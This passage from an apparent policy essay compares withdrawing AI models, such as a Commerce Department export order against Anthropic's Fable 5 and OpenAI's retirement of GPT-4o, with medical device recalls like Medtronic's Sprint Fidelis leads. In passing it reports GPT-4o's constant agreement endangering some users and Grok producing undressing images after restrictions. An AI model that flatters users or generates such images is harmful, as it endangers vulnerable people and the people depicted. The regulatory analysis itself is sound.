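| Scope | The device in question, with limits where removal would endanger patients | All foreign nationals; in practice, all users worldwide |
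| Return | Under the terms of the order, which the FDA can change or withdraw after a hearing | No criteria at the start; terms settled in negotiation |

The entry for notice may be slightly unfair to the government. According to Bove, Politico reported that officials had asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. If they asked before 12 June, the company had some warning. But Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence when the letter arrived.

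Four members of the House, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department about most of these points on 18 June. They asked whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem, whether other models had the same capability, and what criteria would decide when access returned (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Two of the four were Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act the following month. Obernolte's bill would require every order to list the conditions for lifting it, which looks like a direct response to what happened in June.

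The legal basis was also weak. Lutnick relied on a rule about exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreign nationals from everywhere. He had to treat a user's access to a model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the related argument that a user who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code.

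No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a startup that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A short suspension is hard to challenge because it may end before a judge can rule. Kessler told the committee that the department hadn't consulted other agencies the way it does for a licence application, and that the law didn't require it to.

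The order is a poor precedent for a recall like the Cortrak's because it didn't follow any reported injuries. The department acted on what somebody might do with the models, which isn't improper in itself, since the FDA doesn't have to wait for victims either. But nobody had to decide whether the models had caused a death, how many people had used them safely or whether Anthropic had broken a promise about how they would perform. Those questions were the difficult parts of the feeding-tube case, as they would be in a case about a chatbot and a suicide.

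The order also differed in purpose, since a device recall protects the people who use the device, while the Commerce Department wanted to keep a working product away from certain people. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else. The case does show that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours of an order, and that export law lets officials demand this with very little explanation.

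The withdrawal also did harm that a safety regulator would have to consider. Organisations were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden loss weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. According to Sobhan, some European politicians called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". Europe's own regulator had no part in the decision that cut off European users.

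Legion claimed that each day without Fable 5 disrupted its product and operations. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* notes that the model had been public for little more than three days when it was withdrawn, so Legion may not have built much on it. Withdrawing a model that people have used for a year would do far more damage.

### What users lost with GPT-4o

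On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been available for 15 months, from ChatGPT for most users. There was no recall or safety order, and OpenAI thought it was giving people a better product.

Many users objected when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Some had built their work around GPT-4o and found that their usual prompts no longer gave the results they wanted. Others described losing a friend, a partner or the only listener they had, and said that GPT-5 seemed cold. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, but not for free users. He later called it a mistake to remove models so suddenly when people depended on them.

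OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could be several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again. OpenAI had already added settings for a warmer tone to its newer models, which addressed part of the complaint.

Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the August protest. Lai found that people were angry mainly because they relied on the model for work or were emotionally attached to it. The lack of any choice then turned private disappointment into a campaign about users' rights. The study explains why people objected, but it doesn't measure whether anyone's health suffered. It also can't show how many users were distressed or for how long, since people who didn't mind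 the change had no reason to post under a protest hashtag.

In an earlier case, the company behind Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play from its chatbots in February 2023 but kept the app online. Researchers led by Julian De Freitas at Harvard Business School found that users' Reddit posts then became more negative and mentioned mental health more often. Many users wrote as if the companion they knew had died, although the character had the same name. The company restored the feature for existing customers in March.

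The Replika case suggests that correcting a chatbot can feel to users like removing it, if the correction changes a personality they are attached to. A regulator could reduce this harm by asking for the narrowest change that works, such as a different response to talk of suicide, and leaving the chatbot's manner alone where it can. With GPT-4o that would have been only partly possible, because the constant agreement that some users loved also made the model dangerous to others.

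The people most attached to GPT-4o probably included many of its loneliest users, and losing it suddenly could endanger them whether it had been helping or harming them. Their distress is a reason to plan a withdrawal carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the withdrawal is right. Nor does their grief prove that the product was harmful and that they are better off without it, though that may be true for some of them.

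### Patients who depend on a recalled device

Doctors have faced a harder version of this problem with implants. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis leads, thin wires that connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart. The wires could fracture, causing the defibrillator to give painful shocks for no reason or fail to give one when the patient needed it. About 268,000 had been implanted worldwide.

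Medtronic recalled the unused leads but advised against routinely removing those already implanted, because removal was riskier for most people than leaving a working lead in place. By March 2009 the company had identified 13 deaths that might be connected with the leads, including four that occurred as doctors tried to remove them. For patients who kept their leads, Medtronic offered new software that monitored for early signs of a fracture and sounded an alarm.

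Withdrawing a device can also hurt people when no surgery is involved. After Philips recalled its breathing machines in 2021, many patients waited months for a replacement, and some more than a year. They had to choose between using a machine with suspect foam and leaving their sleep apnoea untreated. The FDA told people who relied on the recalled ventilators not to stop using them before speaking to their doctor.

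AI systems are easier to withdraw than most medical devices because removing them doesn't require surgery and users can usually switch to another chatbot quickly. But the substitute may lack the user's history or a function that a business relies on, and it may have the same fault.

### When a correction is safer

A rough calculation shows how small the harm of a withdrawal has to be before it is worth it. Take the fault from the earlier example, which seriously harms 120 of a chatbot's 1.2 billion users every week. Suppose that a quick correction prevents 90 percent of these cases and that a full repair takes four weeks. If the corrected chatbot stays online during that time, the number of further cases is

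120 × 0.1 × 4 = 48.

Switching the chatbot off would prevent those 48 cases, but it would do more harm than good if losing the chatbot for four weeks seriously hurt more than 48 people (one user in 25 million). Roughly 1.8 million users may show signs of suicidal planning each week. If losing the chatbot seriously harmed one in 37,500 of them, that would be 48 people, which would cancel out the benefit.

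Nobody has measured that rate, and it could be lower. Some users might be safer offline. Others would move to a competitor's chatbot and face whatever risk it carries, so the withdrawal would prevent fewer than 48 cases.

The result depends a lot on whether the correction works. If it prevents nothing, 480 people are harmed over the four weeks, and the case for switching the chatbot off is ten times as strong. Grok continued to generate images that undressed people after X announced restrictions. A regulator that prefers correction must therefore test it quickly and be ready to order further action.

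Removal is also easier to justify for a product that has few users but is very dangerous to each of them. The companion app in the earlier example seriously harms 10 of its 10,000 users a week. With the same 90 percent correction, four more people would be seriously harmed before the full repair. Withdrawing the app would be better unless doing so seriously hurt more than one user in 2,500. That limit is much easier to meet than one in 25 million, although the app's users are probably more attached to it than the average ChatGPT user is to ChatGPT.

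Medtronic's approach suggests a middle course that fits the European distinction between withdrawal and recall. A regulator could first close a faulty companion chatbot to new users, as Medtronic stopped new implants, and require a correction for existing users. If the correction failed, the company could set a closing date, let users save their conversations, and direct those at risk to human help before the service ended. Two weeks' notice, as with GPT-4o, is probably too short for someone who has talked to the same chatbot every day for a year.

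This gradual approach suits faults that endanger the user. When the danger is to other people, as the Commerce Department feared with Fable 5, a long notice period would mostly help anyone planning an attack. In that case, an immediate restriction makes more sense, preferably on the dangerous function alone.
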